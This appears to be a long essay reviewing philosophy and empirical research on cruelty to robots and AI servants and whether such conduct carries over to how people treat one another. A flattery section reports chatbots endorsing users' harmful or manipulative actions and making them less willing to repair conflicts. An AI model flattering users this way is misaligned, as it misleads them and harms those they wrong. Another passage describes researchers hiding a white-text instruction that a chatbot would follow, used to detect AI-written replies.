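Suppose an actor preparing to play a brutal husband rehearses at home by screaming the script's insults at Emma. His words may be the same as the teenager's. But if we judge him by what he takes pleasure in, as Sparrow's account suggests, he presumably enjoys doing the scene well, so we learn nothing from the rehearsal about how he regards women. Cappuccio and colleagues might find it harder to reassure him, because they think habits can form whatever a person believes, and he is practicing a bully's tone and gestures night after night. They could answer that he also practices stopping when the scene ends. In that case the setting affects which habits form, and a user who thinks of Emma as an appliance might avoid forming a bully's habits for a similar reason.

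Sparrow writes that enjoying representations of unethical behavior is itself unethical, which seems to condemn everyone who has enjoyed a shooting game. Most players probably enjoy winning, or the story, and hardly think about the deaths. A player who keeps a wounded character alive to hear it beg again is more worrying, but even he may just like playing a villain, as readers like a well-drawn murderer. The claim that cruelty to a machine reveals character therefore needs evidence of motive, though not of later behavior. Cappuccio and colleagues likewise distinguish a man who collects sex robots to torture them from one who does the same in a supervised program to overcome his violent urges.

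In February 2015, Boston Dynamics released a video in which an engineer twice kicks its robot Spot hard in the side to show that it can keep its balance. The video has had about 20 million views, and many commenters said they felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel. Sparrow begins from their reaction, but if cruelty to a robot means enjoying its apparent suffering, the engineer isn't cruel. He wants the robot to stay on its feet. Spot feels no pain, whereas kicking a real dog for the same purpose would be cruel even if he took no pleasure in it, because he would be ignoring the dog's pain.

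Cappuccio and colleagues also excuse a worker who routinely kicks prototypes. He has no social relationship with them, they say, and his job requires him not to develop one. That is a good reason not to blame him, but, as with the gentle man in the slaughterhouse, it doesn't show that the job leaves him unchanged. By their own account he has some cause for worry, since he spends his days getting used to ignoring reactions that they want other people to preserve.

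That leaves the user who knows the machine feels nothing. In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that analogies with animals are misleading because animals suffer and robots do not. They also doubt that violence to animals reliably leads to violence to people, since farmers and slaughterhouse workers don't generally become violent toward other people. They add that even if cruelty to humanoids did make people crueler to one another, designers could make the robots look less human and show no signs of pain, which nobody can do with animals. John Danaher quotes their argument at length in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019).

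Flattery replies that Kant's argument depended on how people react to signs of pain, not on a duty to spare the dog pain. People react to such signs in a robot even when they know it feels nothing, as Spot's viewers did. If the user's reactions don't follow his beliefs, his habits may not either. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a reaction need not become a habit. For example, people flinch at films they know to be fiction, but few develop a habit of flinching.

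Danaher instead objects that Johnson and Verdicchio can't simply declare that no robot will ever suffer, because a being's behavior is the best evidence anyone has that it suffers. But he agrees with them that the comparison with animals isn't needed to predict how robot owners will treat people, a question that only evidence about robot owners can settle.

The objection is weaker against the claim that cruelty to a robot reveals a vice. A user who knows that Emma feels nothing can't be callous toward it, any more than the engineer can be callous toward Spot. But he can still enjoy humiliating something with a woman's voice, and the lack of a victim doesn't explain why he enjoys it. A teenager who insults Emma once to hear what it will say is probably just curious, unlike a man who comes home every night and calls it the things he would like to call his wife.

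### What onlookers think

Sparrow regretted that he hadn't been able to test how many people share his intuitions, though his conference audiences seemed to. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) have since tried to test this in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, using online ratings from 146 adults in the United States.

The researchers prepared 40 short stories about people dealing with robots, at ten levels from the least to the most morally acceptable. In one story near the bottom, a woman trips a robot that is cleaning a hallway and laughs when it falls. In one near the top, a woman shares her umbrella with a robot that has to deliver a document in the rain. They randomly assigned each participant to one level. Participants read the four stories at that level and rated each character's virtue on 24 statements covering prudence, justice, courage and temperance. They then answered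 whether the behavior was permissible, right and praiseworthy.

Wang and colleagues concluded that participants praised kindness to robots as much as they condemned cruelty. The more permissible participants thought an act was, the more virtuous they thought the person who did it. The researchers' main evidence is that a cubic curve, which is symmetrical, fitted these ratings best of the seven types they tried.

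That doesn't follow. Every cubic curve looks the same when turned halfway around its center, but praise and blame are symmetrical only if that center lies at the neutral point, where an act is neither good nor bad. Suppose people give an act *x*³ − *x*² + *x* points of credit, where *x* is how good the act is and 0 is neutral. This cubic has its center at ⅓. An act at 1 earns 1 point, while an equally bad act at −1 earns −3, so the bad act gets three times as much blame as the good one gets praise, as Sparrow would expect. Wang and colleagues don't report the coefficients that would show where their curves are centered.

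The permissibility scale is also unreliable. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of questions correlate, and researchers usually want at least about 0.7. The three permissibility questions scored only 0.288, so their combined score may not measure any one thing. Because the curves plot virtue against this scale, the noise could hide a real difference between praise and blame.

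The average virtue scores are better evidence for symmetry because they don't depend on the permissibility questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, characters averaged about 3.1 in the worst stories and 7.9 in the best, which are equally far from the midpoint of 5.5. The averages were about 3.7 in the second-worst stories and 8.3 in the second-best, so in those stories participants praised more strongly than they blamed.

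The stories themselves are a bigger problem. In one of the worst, a doctor ignores safety rules while transferring patients' minds into robot bodies. In one of the best, a faulty robot cashier offers to pay a shopper, who calls the manager and pays for his goods. Sparrow could condemn the doctor and praise the shopper as readily as anyone, because both stories involve people who can be harmed or treated fairly. The story of the woman with the umbrella is a fairer test of his claim, but there are too few stories like it to settle the question.

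The study also measured how onlookers judge people, not whether those people are kind or cruel. Sparrow's claim is partly about how we *should* judge, so a survey can't refute it, though this one gives some reason to doubt that most people share his intuition. If the result holds up, Coeckelbergh doesn't need to urge these participants to praise kindness to robots more, because they already do.

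## How people mistreat robots and how onlookers respond

Participants in Wang and colleagues' survey judged written stories, but other researchers have studied mistreatment more directly. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines robot abuse as actions against robots that resemble human aggression toward other humans. The definition includes insults, obstruction and kicks, and it doesn't require the robot to feel anything.

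Robot abuse is hard to study in a laboratory. As Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) explain in *The morality of abusing a robot*, an ethics board may reject an experiment that invites abuse, advanced robots are expensive to break, and people tend to behave well when they know somebody is watching. So researchers have ordered people to harm cheap robots, observed what happens to robots in public places, or staged and filmed abuse and asked onlookers what they thought of it.

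### Ordering people to harm a robot

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed they were giving increasingly severe electric shocks to another person. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes a version with a robot as the victim, first reported in *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues, 2005). Twenty students and employees of a Dutch university had to teach the robot pairs of words and give it a shock for every mistake, adding 15 volts each time. The robot shook its arms, begged them to stop and complained that the shocks hurt. If a participant wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times. All 20 reached the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 percent in the version of Milgram's experiment that the researchers copied.

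Bartneck and Hu concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing people. That is probably true, but they compared their participants with Milgram's published figures instead of running their own comparison group. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them still gave the maximum shock, so the shock levels can't be used to distinguish callous participants from reluctant ones.

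In a second experiment, 25 students each spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a flashlight. Some robots followed the light well, while others had a badly adjusted sensor and followed it poorly. In every case, a computer then announced that the robot had not become intelligent enough, and the experimenter told the student to kill it with a hammer before it could pass on its "genes". The students hit the robots that followed poorly about three times as often as those that followed well.

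The students may have been reluctant to destroy something that seemed alive, but they may also have thought a smart robot was more expensive. Bartneck and Hu point out that a single hard blow might have been a mercy killing. They had planned to measure how long students hesitated, but a camera fault lost the sound from two thirds of the recordings. In the recordings that still had sound, nearly all the students giggled or laughed as they hammered.

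Sparrow argues that a person who enjoys "torturing" a robot is cruel. Several students in the hammer experiment said they disliked doing it, and one protested, "This is inhumane!", though a stranger watching the recordings could mistake their laughter for enjoyment. Bartneck and Hu compare the laughter to that of Milgram's participants, one of whom said he laughed because he felt trapped. Bartneck and Keijsers later conceded that the experiment may have measured obedience rather than abuse. Either way, it is weak evidence of what people would do to a robot without being told to.

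### Robots in public places

People also attack robots without being told to. In 2015, vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that had hitchhiked thousands of miles. Two years later, a drunk man knocked over a security robot in a parking lot in Mountain View, California. These cases made the news partly because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often people attack robots. Insults are much more common. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites studies in which verbal abuse made up between 10 and more than 40 percent of what people said to artificial agents. The association in the paper's title doesn't show that abusing robots makes people antisocial, because people who are already antisocial may insult robots as they would anyone else.

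The most informative field studies took place in a shopping complex in Osaka, where Japanese researchers sent a humanoid robot called Robovie on patrol. When somebody blocked its path, it politely asked them to move, and if they didn't, it turned around. Children soon made a game of blocking it. In the IEEE Spectrum article *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, Kate Darling reports that some then kicked and punched the robot, a few hit its head with a bottle, and one called it an idiot eight times.

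In the study *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), children abused a robot mainly when they were in groups with no adults nearby. Brščić and colleagues used that pattern to program the robot to predict abuse and leave. It moved away from people shorter than 1.4 meters and toward taller ones, and the children abused it less.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues then interviewed 23 of the worst offenders, aged five to nine. Most said they had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed abusing it. According to IEEE Spectrum, about three quarters described it as humanlike and 13 percent as machinelike, and half thought what they did was stressful or painful for it.

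These children have less of an excuse than an adult who kicks a robot knowing it feels nothing. A child who thinks the robot is in pain and hits it for fun is being cruel, even though the belief is false. However, the published percentages don't show whether the children who enjoyed the abuse were the same ones who thought the robot felt pain. The researchers also interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Perhaps the children who walked past also thought it could suffer, and left it alone for that reason.

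The company children keep seems to strongly affect how they treat robots. Darling contrasts the Osaka children with children whom the radio program *Radiolab* asked to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby (a talking furry toy) upside down. They were happy to leave the Barbie on its head, but they worried about hurting the Furby when it protested, although they knew it was a toy. Something similar happens among adults. *This robot stinks!* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study of a hospital delivery robot. Nurses on one ward adjusted their routines to suit the robot, while nurses on another treated it badly and locked it away when they could. The nurses' individual characters are unlikely to explain this difference, which supports Coeckelbergh's view that a group's habits can explain how its members treat a robot.

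### Robots that resemble women or people of color

Evidence that people abuse some robots because they look like women or Black people would support the claim that users can act out contempt for a group on a machine. *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (2018) describes a supervised classroom in which more than 38 percent of students abused a female virtual assistant. Without a male version for comparison, we can't tell how much of this abuse had to do with gender.

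The same paper mentions that people who abuse a genderless agent sometimes assign it a female gender, apparently because this makes the abuse easier. A user who does this is drawing on contempt for women, and the designer did not suggest that the agent was female. A neutral voice therefore wouldn't stop everyone from treating Emma as a woman.

The paper compared online comments about three female robots: Bina48, which looks Black, Yangyang, which looks Asian, and Nadine, which looks white. Commenters dehumanized Bina48 and Yangyang more than Nadine. But the paper included only one robot of each race, so the difference might have another cause, such as how lifelike each robot was or who came across it online. To get clearer evidence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to robots that differ only in apparent race or gender and compare how often people insult each one.

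### How onlookers judge abuse

Bartneck and Keijsers wanted to know whether people think abusing a robot is as bad as abusing a human. They used a 2019 spoof video in which engineers torment a humanoid robot until it turns on them. The special-effects company behind it had filmed a human actor and drawn the robot over him, so the researchers had two versions of the same acts. They showed one version or the other to 166 people online, then excluded 39 who had seen the footage before or thought it looked unrealistic.

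Participants rated 14 clips of abuse, which ranged from insults to a shooting, on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The average was 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not statistically significant, and the results make a true difference of more than about 0.4 points unlikely.

This doesn't mean that people think robots matter as much as humans, because each participant rated only one version of the shooting. Participants who saw the robot shot may have judged it by the standards for treating valuable equipment, while those who saw the man shot judged it by the standards for treating people, and both groups could have chosen "unacceptable". Anyone who saw both shootings would surely think shooting the man was worse. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*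 cites earlier studies which found that people feel less empathy for an abused robot than for an abused person.

In two final clips, the victim fought back. Participants found this less acceptable from the robot (2.99) than from the human (3.74), because they saw the robot's identical actions as more abusive. Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people think a robot deserves protection but has no right to defend itself, which is roughly how many people think of animals. In an earlier study they cite, 15-year-olds watched an experimenter lock a protesting Robovie in a closet. Just over half thought it wrong to hurt the robot by locking it away or by crushing it once nobody needed it. But fewer than one in ten saw anything wrong with owning and selling it, and the vast majority didn't think it should be paid.

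If these teenagers are typical, people's objections to abuse are a poor guide to what they think of servitude. Many of them would presumably object to someone insulting Emma, and perhaps to the company scrapping it, but not to the lease. A critic who considers ownership itself degrading can't count their sympathy for Robovie as agreement.

### Whether a humanlike form makes a difference

Carlson and colleagues staged the abuse in person. Small groups of students imagined a shipwreck, chose which supplies to save, and reported their choices to either a small humanoid robot or a laptop showing a similar face. One member of each group was an actor who read out the answers, and the machine always got two of them wrong. In half the groups the actor stayed neutral, while in the others he rolled his eyes and insulted the machine with remarks such as "This robot is stupid".

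In a study by Carlson and colleagues, the 80 participants saw more mistreatment when a man insulted a robot than when he insulted a laptop, at least when the researchers supplied a definition of mistreatment. When participants were asked only whether he had mistreated the machine, yes or no, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also felt more sympathy for the insulted robot, though only mildly. These differences may have come from the robot's behavior rather than its shape, because when it apologized for a mistake, it hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears, which the laptop couldn't do. The results are also less certain than they look because the researchers analyzed the participants as if each had responded independently, although members of a group had watched the same scene together.

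Participants thought the robot was more capable of emotion after seeing the actor insult it than after seeing him treat it neutrally. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel likewise suggest in *I saw it on YouTube!* (2020) that watching someone abuse a robot may strengthen people's tendency to humanize it. If so, the robot seems like a victim partly because of the abuse itself.

In their 2025 study, Yang and colleagues showed each of 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tears the legs off a spiderlike robot. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot until it falls, and in the third they hit, shove and taunt a humanoid. Viewers reported more anger over the treatment of the two-legged robot and the humanoid (4.2 and 4.1 on average) than over that of the spider (3.0). Yang and colleagues report the same pattern for guilt, but their figures show a significant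 difference only for the two-legged robot. Software that read viewers' faces through their webcams also detected more anger in response to the video of the two-legged robot than to the other two.

Yang and colleagues conclude that humanlike form drives people's urge to protect robots. The videos don't quite establish this, because they also differed in what people did to the robots. Kicking something that keeps getting up looks like bullying, whereas pulling parts off a machine can look like a test, and several viewers took it that way. Viewers' facial expressions also don't fit the conclusion well. They rated the humanoid most humanlike, by a small margin, but showed hardly any more anger when watching it than when watching the spider. Yang and colleagues also call this robot a humanoid when describing the methods but "four-legged" when describing viewers' comments, which makes the many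 comparisons with animals hard to interpret.

A humanlike form may not protect a robot from abuse, even if it makes onlookers more sympathetic. Most of the children who attacked Robovie thought it was humanlike, and some may have enjoyed attacking it for that reason.

### What the abuse tells onlookers about people

Viewers of the spider video mostly discussed property and whether the machine could feel. Those who saw the other two robots talked more about the people in the video. One viewer asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) divided viewers by how far they valued care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, and found that both halves criticized the abusers' character when the robot had two legs. The paper evidently describes the same viewers as the 2025 study, since both give the same sample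 size, average age and anger scores, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings.

Among viewers who gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, about 40 percent of those who saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid supported some legal protection for robots. Most of those who saw the spider thought property law was enough. The paper emphasizes differences in how the two halves reasoned, but these come from the researchers' interpretation of written comments. In the numerical results, moral outlook affected only how willing people were to be physically near the robot.

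Several viewers predicted that someone who mistreats robots will go on to mistreat animals or people. This is the first premise of the Kantian argument, and their predictions aren't evidence for it. Yang and colleagues didn't study the abusers in the videos, and neither they nor the researchers in Osaka and Eindhoven tracked how anyone later treated other people.

The comments are better evidence that robot abuse could lower people's opinion of one another, even if the abusers themselves never change. One viewer felt "ashamed" to belong to the human race, and another said the video made them think about how cruel humans can be. This resembles an expressive harm, except that these viewers didn't say the abuse insulted them. They seem to have thought less of people because of what they saw people do. A few comments can't show how common this reaction is or how long it lasts.

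Parents have more specific worries. Naggita's doctoral thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), includes an experiment from the pandemic that she and her colleagues first published in 2022. They showed 332 parents of children aged three to twelve a video of a young woman playing a guessing game with a small humanoid robot, a smart speaker or a tablet. After four wrong guesses, she either gave up calmly or lost her temper, cursing the device, shaking it or slamming it down. The researchers asked the parents to imagine that the woman was their child.

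The outburst worried parents more than the calm ending did (4.15 against 3.02 on a five-point scale) and made them much more willing to scold the child or take the device away. Seventy-two percent of those who saw an outburst said the woman had mistreated the device, compared with 12 percent of those who saw the calm ending. The robot's body made little difference. Parents were no more worried about the robot than about the speaker, and they rated the two about equally humanlike. That may be because the speaker also talks, and because watching an adult actress on film is a weak substitute for watching one's own child hit something with a face.

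Naggita also asked the worried parents what concerned them. The most common answer, from 29 percent, was a lack of patience and perseverance, although some of these parents had seen only the calm ending. Another 24 percent mentioned poor emotional control, and about as many mentioned aggression or rudeness. Children can also lose patience with things like jigsaw puzzles, so much of what troubled these parents had little to do with whether the device resembled a person.

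## Whether conduct toward machines carries over to people

Several viewers of the robot-abuse videos predicted that the abusers would go on to mistreat people. Psychologists call it carry-over, or spillover, when dealing with a machine causes someone to treat people differently. The teenager who insults Emma and is also rude to his teachers shows carry-over only if he is ruder to them than he would have been if Emma had never come to the house.

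According to the Kantian argument, mistreating a machine might make people treat one another worse. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that merely living with an obedient machine might have the same effect, even in a family that never insults it. Most of the experiments measure whether people behave differently after dealing with a partner they believe to be a machine, which doesn't directly test either possibility.

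### Habit, ideas about minds, mood and release

The simplest explanation of carry-over would be habit. Someone who gives a machine orders all day may keep doing it when the listener is a person. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this "norm leakage". They argue that chatbot users drop "please" and "could you" because a curt command seems more efficient, and that they never have to make amends because a chatbot can't take offense. They reviewed other researchers' experiments but didn't run their own, so norm leakage is a hypothesis. If it is right, the effect should grow with months of practice.

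Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, put more weight on ideas about minds. People understand one another with the help of *schemas*, mental models of familiar kinds of things. You know what embarrassment is like for you, for example, and you use that to guess how a blushing colleague feels. Guingrich and Graziano think that a chatbot that seems to have a mind activates the same schema as a person does, so that the way someone treats the one affects how they treat the other. The user needn't believe that the chatbot is conscious. They cite an online experiment with 469 people, in which Jaime Banks found that participants explained humanlike machines' behavior by what the machines supposedly thought or knew, whether or not they said the machines had minds. On this theory a dishwasher should produce no carry-over, and Emma should produce more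 than a smart speaker. (Kim and McGill have argued that humanlike machines also make people seem less human, which is a different effect.)

Mood could also produce the same behavior. A man who has just shouted at his AI servant, Emma, may still be annoyed when his daughter walks in. But a jammed printer might have annoyed him just as much, and he would probably have calmed down by dinner. This kind of carry-over would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of humanlike servants.

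Some people hope that taking out anger on a machine leaves less of it for other people. The designer Michal Luria and colleagues have proposed "cathartic objects" for this purpose. One is a cushion that vibrates when someone pokes it with a sharp tool, and shakes harder with each new tool until they all fall out. Luria also imagined a humanlike bust that reacts with pain when people throw knives at it. Guingrich and Graziano call the hoped-for effect *relief* and its opposite *practice*, and they think practice is much more likely. They cite research in which venting anger failed to reduce aggression and sometimes increased it. This is a good reason not to recommend venting anger on chatbots, but it doesn't justify their further conclusion that bullying a chatbot could only make people more aggressive toward others, since that research was mostly about venting in general.

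### A few minutes with an AI partner

For *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,261 people for two studies. Each participant had two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a photo with a partner's help. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person named Alex. The partner was always GPT-4, with slightly different instructions so that Alex would write like a person. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!" by "Taylor", who was supposedly another participant.

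People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower scores, even when they believed Taylor would never see the scores. The difference was small, between 0.21 and 0.24 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought they had worked with an AI would be the harsher judge about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups didn't differ.

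Participants had also been more demanding and less warm toward the AI than toward Alex, though no less polite. Tey and colleagues conclude that the demanding attitude spilled over onto Taylor. They may be right, but how people talked to their partners and how they scored Taylor could have differed for separate reasons. The studies also lacked a third group that wrote captions alone, so we can't tell whether the AI made people harsher or Alex made them kinder. Someone who has just joked with one stranger may feel friendlier toward the next.

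Which explanation is right hardly matters for an office worker who replaces a human colleague with an AI, because Taylor gets the lower score either way. It matters more for Emma, because a family that leases a robot to do chores they used to do themselves isn't giving up a human partner. If the effect comes only from missing the good influence of human company, the family has nothing to worry about.

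Giving someone's pun a low score is also a mild way to treat them badly. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, studied choices that affected a real partner. In two experiments, 4,171 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They played ten rounds with a partner they believed to be either a bot or a human, then ten with a new human partner. The first partner was always a program that cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random, or played *tit for tat*, copying the other player's last move.

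People who had played against a supposed bot cooperated less with the next person. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were about half those of people who had played against a supposed human. But playing a bot had also made people more suspicious that their second partner wasn't real, which could explain some of the difference. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people differently for the second game. The difference in suspicion disappeared, and the odds of cooperating were only about a quarter lower for people who had played a bot. At that rate, someone who would otherwise have cooperated half the time would do so about 43 percent of the time.

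Habit doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although people cooperated less with bots and so had more practice at defecting. The difference remained after Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how each person had played the first game. They suggest that people feel less empathy for a bot and that this lack of empathy persists afterward. In the second experiment, participants who expected to play a bot reported less empathy for their partner, and those who reported less empathy cooperated less with the next person. Adjusting for empathy made the bot's effect somewhat smaller. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people who feel empathy for a bot may be more cooperative with everyone.

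If Harrell and Traeger are right, though, their result fits poorly with the schema theory. Guingrich and Graziano expect more carry-over from a machine that seems to have a mind. In the prisoner's dilemma, the harm apparently came from a partner that seemed to have none, and a more lifelike bot might have done less harm by arousing more sympathy. Both accounts could be true of different machines or different kinds of conduct, but together they are not evidence that humanlike machines are especially corrupting.

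The first partner's behavior also affected how people treated the next person, to about the same extent whether they thought that partner was a bot or a human. People whose first partner had played tit for tat or had always cooperated were more cooperative with the next person than those whose partner had chosen at random. In the second experiment, this difference faded within about five rounds. Those whose partner had always defected at first cooperated as much as those whose partner had chosen at random, but soon cooperated less.

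The bot that always cooperated was most like Emma, since it never retaliated however badly people treated it. Participants took advantage of it more than they did of a partner that played the same way but that they believed was human. Yet they were better partners afterward than people who had played a random bot, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unlimited compliance spoiled people. An earlier experiment points the other way. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2019 study by Velez and colleagues in which 184 people played a video game and then had a chance to be generous to a stranger. A helpful teammate made players more generous if they thought it was human, but less generous if they thought it was a computer.

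Neither game involved giving orders. A bot that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma is more like a generous opponent than a servant, and people may feel a gratitude toward it that they don't feel toward something they lease.

### Blaming and praising ChatGPT

In all the studies described so far, participants could treat the machine however they liked. To find out whether mistreatment carries over to people, researchers have to assign some participants to mistreat a machine and others not to. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) did something similar with American employees who supervised other people. Participants used ChatGPT to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had caused health complaints, then to get advice on whether the company should warn its customers. The researchers told some to praise ChatGPT's answers, some to blame it by saying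 it should feel ashamed, some to express anger, and some to stay neutral.

Afterward, each participant had five minutes to answer an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who admitted to forgetting a testing step before a product went out. Participants weren't allowed to use AI. To catch those who did, the researchers hid an instruction in white type to use the word "oblivious". A person wouldn't see it, but a chatbot would follow it if someone pasted the text in. The researchers threw out the 19 replies that contained the word, which left 151.

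Supervisors who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion to Jamie than those who had praised it (average ratings of 2.21 versus 1.38). Their emails were more hostile (2.08 versus 1.21) and expressed more disappointment (2.78 versus 1.61). The gap in negative emotion is around 0.7 standard deviations, roughly three times the effect on Taylor's score, though it comes from much smaller groups.

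In these results, Bernays and colleagues compare blame only with praise. They also had a neutral group, but they don't report that the emails in either the blame or the praise group differed from those in the neutral group. Blaming ChatGPT may have made supervisors harsher, or praising it may have made them gentler while blaming it had no effect. A parent deciding whether to stop a child from insulting Emma would need to know which explanation is correct.

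They also report no such difference for the people who expressed anger. If practice at hostility explained the emails, expressing anger should have had at least as strong an effect as blaming. Blame may have carried over because the two tasks were so similar. Participants had just spent several minutes telling one underperformer that it ought to be ashamed when they heard from another. Some may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to continue in the same tone.

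Mood could also explain the result. In this experiment, ChatGPT's answers improved more when people praised it than when they stayed neutral, so those who praised it may have been in a better mood because the work had gone well. The experiment is still the best evidence that treating a machine badly rather than well can affect how someone treats a person, but it covers only a few minutes of scripted blame and one email to a fictional person.

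### Three weeks with a companion

In a longer study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

Overall, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, to social health (which includes how people feel about the things they do with others), or to whether people thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but not after three.

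This is only partly reassuring. A study with fewer than 80 people in each group would detect an effect as small as the one on Taylor's score only about a third of the time. Participants also answered questions about their own social lives, so a man could become more demanding with his wife and still report that he was satisfied with his marriage. And Replika is a companion, so participants presumably chatted with it more than they gave it orders.

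The trial also partly tested the theory about schemas. People who attributed more of a mind to Replika said that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano regard this as evidence of how carry-over works. But these participants' scores on the separate social health scale were no better or worse than anyone else's. Someone who enjoys talking to Replika may see a mind in it and think it is doing them good without treating their friends any differently. Some participants even attributed mental states to the word games, and the more they did so, the larger the effect they reported on their relationships.

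An earlier survey, *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023), has a similar limitation. Its 82 regular Replika users rated the app's effect on their social interactions at 5.16 on average, on a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), while people who had never used it expected it to be harmful. The users knew more about the app, but they came largely from an online forum for Replika users, and people whose relationships it had damaged may have already left the forum.

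### Flattery

Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, and Emma's thanks for insults are an extreme case of this common fault. In a *Science* study summarized by Gu and colleagues, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human respondents did, even when users described manipulating or harming somebody. In experiments, a single flattering conversation made people more confident that they were right and less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it. Participants also preferred and trusted the flattering systems.

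These results concern servility more than human likeness. A text chatbot with no face, voice or name can still agree with everything a user says, and a person who did the same could presumably do as much damage. So a company couldn't solve the problem by making Emma look less human.

The effect also differs from carry-over in the usual sense. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right to shout at his sister, it gives him a poor reason not to apologize. He may follow this bad advice without picking up any habit from the chatbot. Gu and colleagues expect flattery to have a broader effect. They think it rewards curt and self-serving requests, and that heavy users may come to expect capable people to have no views of their own and grow impatient when someone objects. To test this, researchers would have to study how users of a flattering chatbot treat people in matters they never discussed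 with it.

### Children and adults who use voice assistants

Parents worry most about children, who are still learning how to talk to people. Garg and Sengupta, cited by Guingrich and Graziano, followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. They reported that children who gave loud commands to the device often used the same aggressive tone with friends and family. One father said his son would start shouting if he didn't listen, because Google responded to shouting and the boy thought his father would too. The study lasted longer than any of the experiments, but it had no comparison group of families without an assistant, so the children may have shouted for other reasons.

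Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, avoided this problem by using a nonsense word that no child could have learned at home. An animated character on a tablet taught 22 children aged five to ten that they could say "bungo" to speed it up whenever it began to speak very slowly. Then a second character, a parent and a researcher the child hadn't met each slowed down in the same way, without mentioning the word.

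Seventeen of the 22 children said "bungo" to the second character. When parents tried drawing out their speech in the laboratory, 13 of 19 children said it to them, and 11 of 20 did so again at home. But only four of the 22 said it to the researcher. Most waited politely while she dragged out her question, though some grinned or glanced at their parents.

The children clearly could carry a way of speaking from a machine to a person, but they did it knowingly. They said "bungo" matter-of-factly to the characters and as a joke to their parents, and several parents described it as something private between them. One girl told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying it. This makes it less likely that a child who barks at Emma will bark at a teacher, and somewhat more likely that he will try it on his mother. The test is limited, however, because "bungo" isn't rude and the adults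 were deliberately imitating the machine. A tone of voice may also be harder to control than a made-up word.

The main study of adults found no connection between how polite people are to digital assistants and how polite they are in general. Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, surveyed and observed 274 people to measure both. According to a press release from their university, BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019), they had expected to find a connection but found little reason to worry. Gaskin concluded that adults don't need to say "please" to Siri. They thought the result might be different for children, or for robots with expressive faces, but they hadn't studied either.

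Burton and Gaskin didn't assign anyone to be curt, so their study can't rule out carry-over. It does weaken the suspicion that people who bark at Siri must be rude people. Saying "Siri, timer, ten minutes" may be no ruder than pressing a button, even though such a clipped request would be brusque if made to a cook. Abuse may reveal more about a person's character, since the 2018 study of verbal disinhibition found that antisocial people were more abusive to robots.

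Good behavior could also carry over. *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021) describes an experiment in which 61 children aged eight to ten took turns with a robot in a game against a computer. After each of four rounds, they could give away stickers. Some children saw the robot give away many of its own stickers, and others saw it give away fewer. Those who saw it give away many gave away more themselves and came to believe that more children share.

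This supports Coeckelbergh's hope that robots might help people become kinder, but not the part about practice, because the children were copying the robot, or had learned from it what other children do, rather than being kind to it. By the same reasoning, a robot that puts up with every insult might teach a child that people should put up with insults. Hardly anyone discusses that risk, because critics usually imagine the child giving Emma orders rather than learning from her.

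### Violent games, cruelty to animals and a missing experiment

The decades-long dispute about violent video games involves similar evidence. Many of the experiments measure aggression a few minutes after play, for example by how loud a noise a player chooses to blast at an opponent. Critics doubt that researchers can infer much from this about violence outside the laboratory. The same doubt applies to studies that measure how harshly people score a stranger's pun or how coldly they email an imaginary subordinate.

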